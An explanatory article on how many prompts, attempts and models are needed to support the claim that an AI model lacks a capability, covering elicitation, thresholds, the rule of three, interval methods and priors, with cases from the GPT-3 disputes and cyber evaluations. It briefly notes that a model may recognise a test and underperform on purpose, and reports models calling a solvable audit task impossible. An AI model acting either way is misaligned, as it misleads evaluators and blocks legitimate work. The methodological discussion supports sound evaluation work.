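# How many prompts and model instances are needed to support claims that an AI model lacks a capability

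## Why failures prove less than successes

A capability evaluation tests what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do by giving it tasks, such as repairing a computer program or answering a question that needs common sense, and scoring the results. Some evaluations aim to show that a model has a skill. Others, especially where the skill is dangerous, end in an absence claim, a claim that the model lacks the capability or has it only below a stated success rate. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) observes that every major AI laboratory now publishes safety evaluations before it deploys a new model, and regulators have begun to treat these evaluations as their main empirical evidence.

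Suppose an evaluator words one task in 20 different ways, runs a model 15 times on each wording, and gets 300 failures. These failures show only that the model failed on those wordings, with those settings and tools. They do not prove that the model cannot do the task, because a success on the 301st run would refute that claim. How far the result generalizes beyond the tested conditions depends on what the evaluator varied, and how often.

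### The parts of a test

Most of the models at issue are large language models, which produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A prompt is the wording and format an evaluator uses to give the model a task. For example, "What is 17 times 23?" and "17 × 23 =" are different prompts for the same task.

An attempt is one independent run of the model on one task under one prompt. Attempts at the same prompt can differ because the model computes a probability for each possible next token, and software then draws one at random. The sampling temperature controls how strongly that draw favors the most likely token. At temperature 0, the software always takes the most likely token, so repeated runs give the same or nearly the same text, and fifteen runs provide little more evidence than one. At higher temperatures, the runs diverge. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022)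 gives an example from GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI introduced in 2020. When asked about a spurious correlation with Donald Trump's tweets, GPT-3 gave several different invented explanations. Later it gave the same sensible answer every time, perhaps because the model offered under that name had changed.

Few evaluators today test a bare model. A scaffold, or harness, is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated steps. Elicitation means getting a model to perform at its best through prompting, tools, larger budgets or fine-tuning (further training on the kind of task being tested).

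A model instance is one of the models that a claim covers. It can be a separately trained copy, a checkpoint (a state saved during training), a version, or a different model altogether. Many people also use "instance" for parallel runs of one model. *The General Knowledge Turing Test*, a blog post about a game between two ChatGPT "instances" in two browser windows, uses it that way. Those are two runs of one model, and more runs would give no information about any other model.

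### One success, many failures

Here, a model has a capability if it can do the task under at least one specified, realistic way of using it, even if it doesn't do so by default. An evaluator can therefore establish a capability by finding one way that works, but establishing its absence would require knowing that every such way fails, and evaluators never try more than a few.

A success proves nothing if it came from a lucky guess, an answer that leaked into the prompt or a scoring mistake. Kaur expresses the strength of the evidence as a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the model is capable divided by its probability if the model is not. If a procedure yields a false success with probability ε, a success that the evaluator can reproduce favours capability by a factor of 1/ε, which is 100 when ε is one in a hundred. When the hypothesis is that the model could succeed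 under some procedure, a run of failures leaves the ratio close to 1 however long it is, because a model whose skill shows only rarely would produce almost the same run as a model without the skill.

Failures still provide evidence, as Kaur argues at length. The calculations concern harmful outputs, but they also apply to successes. If 520 independent prompts produce no successes, the result favours a true rate of 0.5% over 1% by about 14 to 1, but favours 0.05% over 0.1% by only 1.3 to 1. Such a result is therefore strong evidence against frequent success but almost none against rare success, which is why a claim that a capability is absent needs a stated rate and a confidence bound on it.

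Even a strong result of this kind depends on the procedure that produced it. Kaur stresses that the observed rate depends jointly on the model, the elicitation, the scoring rule and the sampling. A change in any of the last three can change the rate while the model stays the same. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) write in *Frontier Lag*, an audit of published AI evaluations, that a capability claim that leaves out the elicitation is "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

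### The GPT-3 dispute

The argument took its present shape in 2020, over GPT-3. In January of that year, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had already listed easy problems that the previous model, GPT-2, failed to solve. In *My Bet*, Scott Alexander later described a cycle in which a bigger model solves the old examples and the critics find slightly harder ones.

In August 2020, Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis criticized GPT-3 in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, an article in MIT Technology Review. In their best-known example, a thirsty person with a cold pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. In GPT-3's continuation, the person dies. In other completions, someone saws a door in half to get a dining table through, and a lawyer goes to court in a bathing suit. Marcus and Davis concluded that the model learns correlations between words and nothing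 about the world.

*Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (Marcus and Davis, 2020) reports in full the 157 tests behind the article. OpenAI had not given Marcus and Davis access to GPT-3, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran the tests. He ran nine items only at temperature 0. He ran the rest at temperature 0 and also at temperature 0.7 with a top-p of 0.9, which cuts off the least likely tokens, and a frequency penalty of 0.5, which discourages repetition. Each item generally had one attempt per setting.

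That is very thin, and the full record shows how much it mattered. The dining-table item failed at temperature 0, but at the other setting GPT-3 proposed taking the table apart, which the authors marked as a success. With an item about stirring lemonade with a cigarette it went the other way round: success at temperature 0, and at the other setting a digression about the founding of a cremation association. The article printed the failure in both cases. (Anyone can check this only because Marcus and Davis published everything, which few critics or enthusiasts did.)

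The tally was 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers, and the authors called these numbers "essentially meaningless". They had first tried items on AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game that ran on some version of GPT-3, and had thrown out those that the game answered reasonably, without counting them. So the tally cannot give GPT-3's success rate on common sense. It does accidentally show that nearly half the tests succeeded on one configuration of GPT-3 after every item had failed, at least in the authors' judgement, on another.

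People counter this kind of evidence with a maxim from the essayist Gwern: "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." Gwern posted it on 17 July 2020, five weeks before Marcus and Davis's article, but it became the standard reply to them. Gwern's reason was that in the overwhelming majority of cases where GPT-3 had seemed to fail, some other prompt and settings eventually worked.

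Marcus and Davis anticipated the objection. They concede in their article that a longer prompt, which explains that some mixtures are dangerous and offers "dangerous" and "safe" as options, gets the right answer about grape juice. But they reply that nobody can know in advance which wording will work. They are right about reliability, since a person who wants advice on what to drink has no use for a model that needs particular wording. This is a much weaker argument that the model lacks the capability, because a capability that appears under one wording in ten still exists.

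The success with the repaired prompt is weaker evidence than the optimists wanted, though, because the prompt offered two options and a random guess would have been right half the time. By Kaur's measure, one such success favours capability by a factor of 2 at most. Gwern's maxim, taken strictly, makes it impossible to prove that a model lacks a capability, because there is always another prompt to try. An evaluator who keeps rewording the prompt until the right answer appears may also end up supplying the answer.

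Two years later, Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, tested a newer version of the model on 80 of the items. It got 40 right and 32 wrong, with 8 flawed. Alexander had already retried six of the old failures and found that the model now solved four. Davis and Marcus fairly objected that retesting only failures can reveal only improvement. The model solved one sum about frogs on a log in 2020 but got it wrong in 2022, which could reflect a lost ability or just chance, since each item was tried only once.

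All of this concerns a model from 2020 and its early successors. The grape-juice story is not evidence about what the systems of 2026 can or cannot do, but the pattern of the disagreement is still relevant.

### The nonsense questions

A second case from the same summer is more instructive because the fix was properly tested. In *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test*, Kevin Lacker asked GPT-3 nonsense questions, and it answered them seriously, saying for example that the sun has one eye. Nick Cammarata of OpenAI then added a preamble, with two examples, in which an AI answers normal questions and says "yo be real" to nonsense. With this preamble, GPT-3 began to reject the nonsense questions.

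In *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense*, Arram Sabeti tried a longer version of this prompt at temperature 0. GPT-3 correctly classified 14 of 15 nonsense questions and 29 of 36 sensible ones. Most of the errors on sensible questions involved information it did not have access to, such as the password to someone's email. In a separate test, Sabeti rewrote the prompt's nonsense examples as sensible questions, and GPT-3 classified six of the eight as nonsense, including one about why Hawaii has so many rainbows. At one point it also rejected a question about how a hard drive works, when both "how" questions in the prompt were nonsense. Adding two sensible "how" questions to the prompt fixed this.

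The dispute resumed in 2022, when *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense*, a post on the forum LessWrong, used a similar prompt to argue that a newer GPT-3 could reliably tell sense from nonsense. Davis (2022) suspected that the model was separating ordinary questions from unusual ones. He added a third permitted answer, "I don't know", and ran a small set of odd but meaningful questions. GPT-3 called some of them nonsense, including whether there are as many muses as planets, and answered "I don't know" to many easy ones. Davis judged the model better than chance but "certainly not reliable", based on a sample he called very small.

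A commenter on the LessWrong post raised a deeper objection, that the preamble changes the task. Nonsense questions are rare in ordinary text, so a model that hasn't been told to expect them needs strong evidence before calling a question nonsense. The commenter guessed that the starting probability of nonsense is 1 in 10,000 without the preamble and about 1 in 3 with it. Reaching 80% confidence would then take evidence of roughly 40,000 to 1 without the preamble but only 8 to 1 with it, which simple cues such as an odd pairing of words might supply. These probabilities are guesses, but the objection applies to elicitation generally, because a better prompt can make the task easier as well as uncover an ability.

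So the failures Lacker found did not show that GPT-3 was unable to recognise nonsense. Separate tests would be needed to show whether it could do so reliably or without being told to, since the repaired prompt established neither.

### Can, does and will

Much of the disagreement came from confusing what a model can do with what it does when nobody prompts it the right way. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) separates competence, the possession of a capability, from performance, its successful manifestation. It cites a philosophical account in which a system has a capability if and only if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". This doesn't define how often is "reliably", so anyone claiming that a model lacks a capability has to specify a success rate.

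Default performance can be a poor guide to capability. *Learned but Not Expressed* (2026) examined non-causal solutions to stories and problems, such as supernatural ones, which language models tend to leave out. When explicitly asked for such content, three models produced it in 80 to 87% of trials. The check was exploratory, with 30 trials per model and no preregistered plan, so the percentages are rough, but they are enough to refute a claim that the models could not produce such content.

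A model may also refuse a task, or argue that nobody could do it, and a careless scorer will count that as inability. In *Computation, not weight access* (2026), language models had to audit small neural networks for relationships that the researchers had planted in them. Some models insisted that the task was impossible when the format left them no chance to ask a question. An explicit instruction, without any tools, removed these refusals but did not raise the rate at which the models recovered the planted relationships under those conditions. The study recommends counting refusals separately from wrong answers. The problem is harder if a model recognises a test and underperforms on purpose.

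A negative result can still be worth reporting if the claim is limited to what the researchers tried. *Structured but Silent* (2026) found that a probe (a small classifier that reads a model's internal states) could detect more about the capabilities a request calls for than the model put into words. The paper states that this finding applies to the conditions of its evaluation, and that other prompts or training might close the gap.

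### Four things to count

An evaluator who reports failures has sampled attempts, prompts, tasks and models. The proportions differed greatly between the invented evaluation and the 2020 tests.

| What the evaluator samples | The 300 failures | Marcus and Davis |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 15 per prompt | Usually one at each of two settings |
| Prompts | 20 | Usually one per task |
| Tasks | 1 | About 80, some nearly alike |
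| Models | 1 | 1 |

Each needs its own count because having more of one does not make up for having too few of another. A thousand more attempts with a bad prompt only give a more precise estimate of how that prompt performs. *GPT-3: Using Fiction to Demonstrate How Prompts Impact Output Quality* (2020) separated the effects of prompts and repeated attempts on a small scale by running four slightly different prompts five times each, so a reader could compare the variation within a prompt to the variation between prompts.

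The number of models is the easiest count to forget, since it is so often one. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts they audited state their conclusions about "AI" as a category, though the researchers had tested particular models. The 300 failures come from one model on one task, so the evaluator has a sample size of one for both models and tasks.

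## Stating the claim before testing it

The claim that "the model cannot do X" is too vague to determine how many failures would show it. Three hundred failures are ample evidence for some versions of the claim and almost no evidence for others. An evaluator first has to specify which model and tasks the claim covers, which tools and budget the model gets, how much elicitation is done, how low a success rate counts as lacking the capability, and how confident the conclusion has to be.

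*Best Practice* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) advises independent evaluators to define precisely what they are measuring before they test, because the definition limits what they can claim afterwards. They should also list what the definition leaves out. An evaluator who defines the capability only after seeing the results can always find a definition that fits whatever the model failed at.

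### The parts of a claim

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives a good example of a complete statement, although it concerns success, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* AISI estimates that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take human experts 16 minutes. The estimate applies to AISI's testing setup, with 2.5 million tokens per task, and to tasks similar to those in its test suite. Readers need these conditions to check the number or compare it with another.

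The invented evaluation needs the same treatment. Suppose the task in its 300 failed attempts, 15 on each of 20 prompts, was to recover a password from a small test server with a planted flaw. The claim under test might have these parts:

| Part of the claim | In the invented evaluation |
|---|---|
| Model | One dated version, from one provider |
| Tasks | Recovering a password from small servers with this kind of flaw |
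| Prompts | Any wording a security tester might plausibly use |
| Tools and budget | A command line; one million tokens, or about $2, per attempt |
| Elicitation | Two days of work on the prompts, no fine-tuning |
| Threshold (p0) | Success in 0.10% of attempts |
| Confidence | 95% |

The claim is that this version of the model, given a command line, a million tokens and two days' work on the prompts, recovers the password from such servers in fewer than 0.10% of attempts. This is testable, but 300 failures on one server are far from enough to support it. Even if the attempts were independent, a model with a success rate of exactly 0.10% would fail all 300 about 74% of the time.

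Identifying a model requires its checkpoint and provider as well as its name. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, could not complete "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on a network that includes operational technology (the systems that control physical equipment). By May, AISI had tested a newer checkpoint of the model, which completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. The table specifies a provider because the same checkpoint can perform differently depending on who runs it. Providers may limit how much text it can take in or store its weights at lower precision.

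Cooling Tower also shows why the task needs a careful description. AISI warned in April that the failure did not necessarily show that the model was weak at attacking operational technology. The model had got stuck in the ordinary IT sections of the network, so it never reached the part that tested this more specialised skill.

A claim that omits the token budget can be just as misleading. AISI's *More compute, more capability* describes a 20-hour attack exercise, "The Last Ones", that no model AISI tested could complete with fewer than 30 million tokens. Around 8% of the tasks in AISI's main cyber suite were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. If the score is still rising when the tokens run out, AISI treats it as a lower bound on capability. An evaluator who stops at a million tokens should report that the model failed with a budget of a million tokens.

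How much elicitation the claim needs depends on its purpose. The International Network's guide says that evaluators need not always find the upper limit of what a model can do, only the level relevant to their question. Two days of prompt-writing may be a fair test of what an ordinary employee could get from a model, but it is a poor test of what a well-funded criminal group could get. An evaluator making a claim about such a group has to report what they did to match its effort. According to the guide, evaluators should also record which settings they tried and dropped, and whether they switched off the developer's safeguards.

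Finally, a success rate needs a unit. Kaur discusses Anthropic's model card (the developer's published description) for Claude 2, an older model. Anthropic reported that on 4 of 328 prompts, the model gave a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. But it had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not say how many met that standard. Readers can therefore work out the rate per prompt but not per response, although users receive responses. In the invented evaluation, the unit is the attempt. When a human expert probes a model a hundred times, adapting each probe to the last reply, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial.

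### These questions, or questions like them

Most benchmarks are fixed lists of questions, and a score on such a list can mean either benchmark accuracy or generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on exactly the questions in the benchmark, while generalized accuracy is performance on all the potential questions similar to them. These terms come from *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued as AI 800-3.

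The difference between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy is large when a model fails every task it is tested on. Suppose a model always solves 5% of a large pool of server tasks and never solves the rest. If an evaluator draws 20 tasks at random, there is a 36% chance that the model can solve none of them, in which case its benchmark accuracy is exactly zero. A million more attempts at those 20 tasks would give the same result, even though the model's generalized accuracy is 5%.

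An absence claim usually needs generalized accuracy, because the people who rely on it care about tasks the evaluator never ran. An exception is a bank that wants to know whether a model can break into one particular server and can test that server. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, explains that intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they also account for chance in which questions were included in the benchmark. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. NIST lets evaluators choose the measure but wants them to state it. For generalized accuracy, it favours mixed models, which estimate both the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the model.

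No statistical method can make up for test questions that don't represent the ones the claim covers. Kaur gives an extreme case in which all the harmful outputs come from a kind of prompt that users almost always write but the test almost never includes. A test that found no harmful outputs would then put no limit on the rate users see. The same problem applies when a test measures successes. The evaluator therefore needs a reason to believe that the test items resemble those in the claim, and should state that reason for readers.

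The problem comes up twice in the invented evaluation. The 20 prompts are a sample of the wordings a tester might use, unless the evaluator wrote 20 variations of one favourite prompt. The single server is a sample of one from all the servers the claim covers. If the evaluator cannot add more servers, they should narrow the "Tasks" row of the table to this one server.

### Weaker and stronger claims

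The weakest claim that a model lacks a capability is that it failed the specific items it was tested on. The test log is enough to support this claim, barring scoring mistakes. For example, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a September 2026 report by the security firm Irregular on a new OpenAI model, gave results on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. The model solved 86 of them, but none in the group that Irregular had predicted would be hardest. These results describe its performance on those challenges, but predicting how it would do on others of the same difficulty would take more information.

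A weaker claim is that a model does not succeed reliably on a whole class of tasks. Supporting this claim takes few attempts, provided they sample the class fairly, because a model that succeeded half the time would fail five independent attempts in a row only about 3% of the time. But readers tend to take the claim as stronger than it is. On ten long attack scenarios, GPT-6 Astra had an average success rate of 59%, which few people would call reliable. Anyone who took that as a sign that it lacked the capability would be badly wrong, because it succeeded at least once on nine of the ten.

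A claim that the model rarely succeeds on such tasks is much stronger, since it puts the success rate below some small threshold p0. Safety arguments normally need this kind of claim. Sampling can support it if the tasks and prompts represent the population and the evaluator has enough independent attempts. The number of attempts required grows as p0 shrinks.

The strongest claim is that the model cannot succeed under any feasible elicitation. Sampling cannot establish this, because nobody has a list of all feasible procedures to draw from at random. For example, the 300 failures don't show how a fine-tuned copy of the model would do. An evaluator can usefully report that a named team with a month and $50,000 tried certain methods and failed, but concluding that no feasible elicitation would work requires another kind of evidence.

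### Choosing the threshold

Researchers often pick p0 by convention. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) counts a question as within a model's capability if the model's success rate exceeds a small threshold, typically between 0.1% and 1%. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) treats a task as effectively impossible for a model after zero successes in 128 samples. It sets the cut-off at about 2.3% because that is roughly the highest success rate compatible with 128 failures at 95% confidence.

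That cut-off comes from the number of samples the researchers drew, and it may suit their study of training. It would be a bad threshold for a safety claim, because someone who made 50 attempts at a task with a 2.3% success rate would have a 69% chance of succeeding at least once.

A better way is to start from the person who will use the model. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and N independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^N. So the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^N. The claimant decides how large a chance of any success is tolerable, calls it r, and solves for the success rate:

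p0 = 1 − (1 − r)^(1/N)

For a user with N = 50 attempts and a tolerated chance of r = 5%, this gives 1 − 0.95^(1/50), or about 0.10%, which is the threshold in the invented evaluation. When r is small, r/N is nearly the same.

| Attempts available (N) | p0 if a 5% chance of any success is tolerable | p0 if a 50% chance is tolerable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.51% | 6.7% |
| 50 | 0.10% | 1.4% |
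| 1,000 | 0.0051% | 0.069% |

The evaluator has to decide whose attempts to count. If 1,000 people each make 50 attempts at a success rate of 0.10%, they will succeed about 50 times in total, even though each person has only about a 5% chance of succeeding at least once. For a capability that would do serious harm if anyone used it even once, N is the total number of attempts everyone might make, and p0 becomes tiny.

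The formula also assumes that attempts are independent and have the same chance of success. Suppose one wording in 20 always works and the rest never do, for an average success rate of 5%. A user who picks one wording at random and repeats it 50 times has a 5% chance of succeeding, while a user who picks a new wording at random each time has a 92% chance. It is safer to plan for the second user, since people who fail usually try something else.

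The tolerated 5% limits how often the user would succeed even if the claim were true. It is a separate choice from the 95% confidence, which concerns how often the evaluator would make such a claim wrongly. Evaluators can also choose a confidence level other than 95%. Kaur derives how strong the evidence must be from how harmful each of the two possible mistakes would be. If releasing a dangerous model would be 100 times as harmful as delaying a safe one, and the odds before testing are even, the failures have to shift the odds towards safety by a factor of 100 before release becomes the better choice.

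### When a low rate is affordable

Money often limits how many attempts a user can make. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El et al., 2025) divides the cost of one attempt by the success rate to get the expected cost of a correct answer. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the first success takes 1/p attempts on average. At $1 an attempt and a 1% success rate, a correct answer therefore costs $100 on average.

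Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes the same measure for security tests under the name Expected Cost per Success, defined as the total cost of all runs divided by the number of successful ones. A leading model succeeded in 1.7% of runs on a task that involved misused cryptography. At $3.81 a run, each success cost $224. On a harder task, which required moving through a network and exploiting a known flaw, the model succeeded in 4.16% of runs. Each of these runs cost $40.18, so a success cost $965, over four times as much as on the first task despite the higher success rate. Irregular argues that both tasks should count as practically solved because many attackers can afford either sum.

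A second way to set p0 is by cost. If an attempt costs c and a success is worth V to the user, repeated attempts pay off on average whenever p is above c/V. For the invented password task, at $2 an attempt, a success rate of 0.10% means an expected cost of $2,000 per password. That would deter someone who could sell the password for $500, but not someone who could use it to steal $100,000, for whom p0 would have to be 0.002%. A user who spends exactly the expected cost still has about a 37% chance of getting nothing. The cost of an attempt should also include checking the result, which is quick for a password but may take an expert an hour for a proposed proof.

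Irregular says the measure suits attackers who go after many targets and lose little when they fail. A state agency that attacks one closely watched system may get only a few attempts before the defenders notice and close the gap, so the evaluator should use a small N there and ignore the price. Prices also change. Irregular gives the example of a task that costs $500 to solve today and perhaps $50 in a year, which would lower a cost-based p0 tenfold. A claim based on cost therefore needs a date, and preferably a token count so that readers can work out the current price.

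For tasks that a model never solved, Irregular wants evaluators to report how much they spent before giving up, since a failure after $10,000 in tokens means far more than a failure after $2. The 300 attempts at the password cost about $600 and all failed, but the model's true success rate may still be above zero. If it succeeded in 0.5% of independent attempts, a password would cost $400 on average, and the evaluator would still see 300 failures in a row more than one time in five. Erol and colleagues assign an infinite cost to a task with a success rate of zero, but these failures alone don't establish that the password belongs in that category.

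## How many failed attempts are enough

The simplest calculation assumes that the 300 attempts at the password are independent and have the same success rate p. Neither assumption quite holds for 15 attempts on each of 20 prompts, because attempts on the same prompt tend to fail together. This correlation raises the number of attempts needed, so the simplest calculation gives a minimum.

Doctors faced the same problem long before AI evaluators did. When surgeons began to report series of keyhole operations without a death, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded them, in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, that a complication missing from a series can still happen. They recommended estimating the largest plausible risk as 3/n after n patients without the complication, a formula Hanley and Lippman-Hand had set out in 1983 in "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything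 All Right?"

### The bound after zero successes

A run of n independent failures has probability (1 − p)^n, which shrinks as the success rate rises. The 95% upper bound, u, is the rate at which a run of n failures would happen exactly 5% of the time:

(1 − u)^n = 0.05, so u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − u) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small u, ln(1 − u) is close to −u, so u is about 3/n, an approximation called the rule of three.

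| Failures in a row (n) | Exact upper bound | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 20 | 14% | 15% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.0998% | 0.1% |

Five failures are thus compatible with a model that succeeds almost half the time. The 300 failures put the upper limit on the success rate at about 1%. The rule of three always slightly overestimates this limit, but the error rarely matters from about 30 attempts on.

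The 95% means that the method sets the bound too low at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that there is a 95% chance that this model's success rate is under 1%, because that chance also depends on how plausible each rate was before the test. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6, and 300 failures give a bound of 1.5%.

Statistical software often reports a two-sided 95% interval, which leaves a 2.5% chance of error at each end. This raises the upper bound to about 3.7/n, or 1.2% for 300 failures. A claim that a model lacks a capability concerns only the upper end, so the one-sided bound is the right one, but the evaluator should say which bound they used.

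Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, warn against taking the rule to mean that three is a reasonable upper limit on the number of events in a future run. If the password model's true rate were 1%, another 300 attempts would produce three successes on average, and more than three about 35% of the time.

### From the user's attempts to the evaluator's

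A bound of 1% is ten times the 0.10% threshold for the password claim. At a 1% success rate, the user with 50 attempts would succeed at least once about 39% of the time.

The number of failures needed follows from the definition of the threshold. With N attempts for the user and a tolerated chance r of any success, p0 satisfies (1 − p0)^N = 1 − r. The evaluator needs a run long enough that (1 − p0)^n is at most 0.05. Dividing the logarithms removes p0:

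n / N = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − r)

For r = 5%, the evaluator needs 58.4 failed attempts for every attempt the user might make, or about 2,920 for a user with 50 attempts. (Rounding the threshold to exactly 0.10% would give 2,995.) The existing 300 failures are enough for a user with five attempts.

The ratio of required failures to attempts covered by the claim falls to 4.3 if a 50% chance of success is acceptable, and rises to 298 if the limit is 1%. At $2 an attempt, 2,920 attempts cost $5,840, which most laboratories can afford. If the claim covers 1,000 people with 50 attempts each, the evaluator needs 2.92 million failures, which cost $5.84 million.

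### Why the usual error bar disappears

Many evaluation reports calculate uncertainty from the standard error, which for a success rate is

√(p̂(1 − p̂) / n)

where p̂ is the observed rate. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of p̂. After 300 failures, p̂ is zero, the standard error is zero, and the interval runs from zero to zero. It would do the same after three failures.

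The formula estimates uncertainty from how much the results vary, so when every result is the same, it gives an uncertainty of zero. The bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the data to see how much the average moves, has the same problem because every resample of 300 failures contains 300 failures.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that this happens on real benchmarks, including one with 20 tool-use questions and another with 15 competition math problems. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the usual interval when samples are large.) If a model gets all 20 questions wrong, the usual interval implies certainty that its success rate is zero, although the exact upper bound is 14%.

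They also simulated the more general problem by drawing 100 true success rates uniformly between 0 and 1. For each rate, they generated 200 sets of results at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), which made 80,000 simulated evaluations, and they repeated this process five times. Because they knew the true rates, they could measure each type of interval's coverage, which is how often it contained the true rate. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval had a coverage of 92.5%. Its coverage was worse on smaller sets, while two alternatives, the Wilson interval and a Bayesian interval, stayed close to their stated level.

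Absence claims concern rates near zero, but only about 1% of the simulated rates behind the 2.5-point shortfall were below 1%. Further simulations used fixed rates of 50%, 80% and 95%, the last of which is equivalent to 5% with successes and failures swapped. The usual interval performs far worse near zero. A model with a true success rate of 0.5% fails all 300 attempts about 22% of the time. When that happens, the interval collapses to zero and misses the true rate, so its real coverage is about 78%.

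More attempts do not reliably improve coverage, either. At the same true rate, coverage is 94.5% with 591 attempts but 79.2% with 592, because the interval after a single success then ends just below 0.5%. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, call this behaviour chaotic and conclude that the textbook advice on when the usual interval is safe can't be trusted.

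### Choosing a better interval

The exact bound in the table above is the zero-success case of the Clopper-Pearson interval, which contains the rates at which the observed result would not be too surprising. The interval guarantees at least the stated coverage at every true rate, but it is often wider than necessary.

The Wilson interval uses a normal approximation but computes the spread from each candidate success rate instead of the observed one, so it keeps a nonzero width even when every attempt fails. In that case its upper limit is z² / (n + z²), where n is the number of attempts and z is 1.645 for a one-sided 95% bound or 1.96 for a two-sided 95% interval.

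The Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a distribution that describes how plausible each success rate was before the test. The usual choice is a Beta(a, b) distribution, which one can read as a successes and b failures in earlier attempts. After n failures, the distribution becomes Beta(a, b + n), and the 95% bound is the rate below which 95% of this posterior lies. Beta(1, 1) treats all rates from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), puts more weight near 0 and 1.

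For 300 failures, these methods give the following bounds:

| Method | One-sided 95% bound | Upper end of two-sided 95% interval | Chance of 300 failures at the one-sided bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual standard error | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0.99% | 1.22% | 5% |
| Wilson | 0.89% | 1.26% | 7% |
| Beta, uniform prior | 0.99% | 1.22% | 5% |
| Beta, Jeffreys prior | 0.64% | 0.83% | 15% |

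Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Bayesian interval over Clopper-Pearson, which they consider too conservative. Brown and colleagues recommend Wilson or Jeffreys for small samples. This is good advice for a benchmark score, where the true rate could be anywhere and an overly wide interval wastes information. For an absence claim, the last column matters more. A model with a true rate of 0.64% would fail all 300 attempts 15% of the time, so a Jeffreys bound does not offer the protection most readers expect from "95%". An evaluator who wants that protection should use the exact bound, which is also the easiest to calculate.

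The uniform prior nearly matches the exact bound because it amounts to adding one more failure to the data. This agreement is partly luck, since Tuyl and colleagues found that only the uniform prior and one due to Zellner, among the common priors meant to express ignorance, agree with the rule of three.

### How much the prior matters

With plenty of successes and failures, the choice among these priors hardly affects the result. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) shows that the choice matters a great deal when there are no successes. A Beta(a, a) prior with a very small a puts almost all its weight near 0 and 1. A few failures rule out the values near 1, and the upper bound falls towards zero even if there were few attempts. An evaluator who uses that prior has practically decided before testing that the capability is absent.

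Winkler and colleagues conclude that analysts should use their prior knowledge. Their main example, from Hanley and Lippman-Hand, is a new contrast agent for X-rays that caused no serious reactions in its first 167 patients, while the old agent caused them in 0.15% of patients. The rule of three puts the new agent's risk at up to 1.8%, twelve times the old risk, which few doctors would find plausible. A prior with a mean of 0.15% and a 95% chance that the risk is below 0.75% lowers the bound to 0.11%. When they kept the same mean but varied the strength of the prior widely, the bound never exceeded 0.4%.

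In AI evaluation, the same method can raise the bound. Suppose an earlier version of the password model succeeded in 2 of 100 attempts, and the evaluator gives those attempts the same weight as attempts on the new version. The prior is then Beta(2, 98), and after 300 failures of the new version the bound is 1.2%.

Bowyer and colleagues are warier of informative priors, because the choice of prior can be arbitrary and introduce bias. Their concern is reasonable when the developer choosing the prior also wants to release the model. The safest practice is to report the exact bound, then any Bayesian result with the prior used, so a sceptical reader can substitute another.

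Unlike a single bound, a posterior distribution allows the evaluator to average over the possible success rates. With a uniform prior, the chance that a user with 50 attempts succeeds at least once after the 300 failures is 14%. With the Jeffreys prior, it is 7%. Both exceed the tolerated 5% but are well below the 39% from the upper bound, which assumes nearly the worst rate the data allow. With the uniform prior, 949 failures would bring the average chance down to 5%, while 2,920 would be needed for 95% confidence that the chance is no higher than 5%. For a decision based on expected harm, the evaluator can reasonably use the smaller number if people accept the prior.

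Using an upper bound to be cautious can also backfire. Smith's newborn daughter was the first to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The rule of three put the false-positive rate at up to 0.023%, and that upper bound implied a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder. The average rate from a prior based on expert advice gave a 5.3% chance. The upper bound therefore made the positive result easier to dismiss. Similarly, an evaluator who assumes the highest plausible rate of false successes in automatic scoring will be too quick to dismiss a real success as a scoring error.

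### When one or two attempts succeed

A model that has a genuine success may still have a success rate below the threshold. In 300 attempts, the exact upper bound on that rate is 0.99% with no successes, 1.57% with one, and 2.08% with two.

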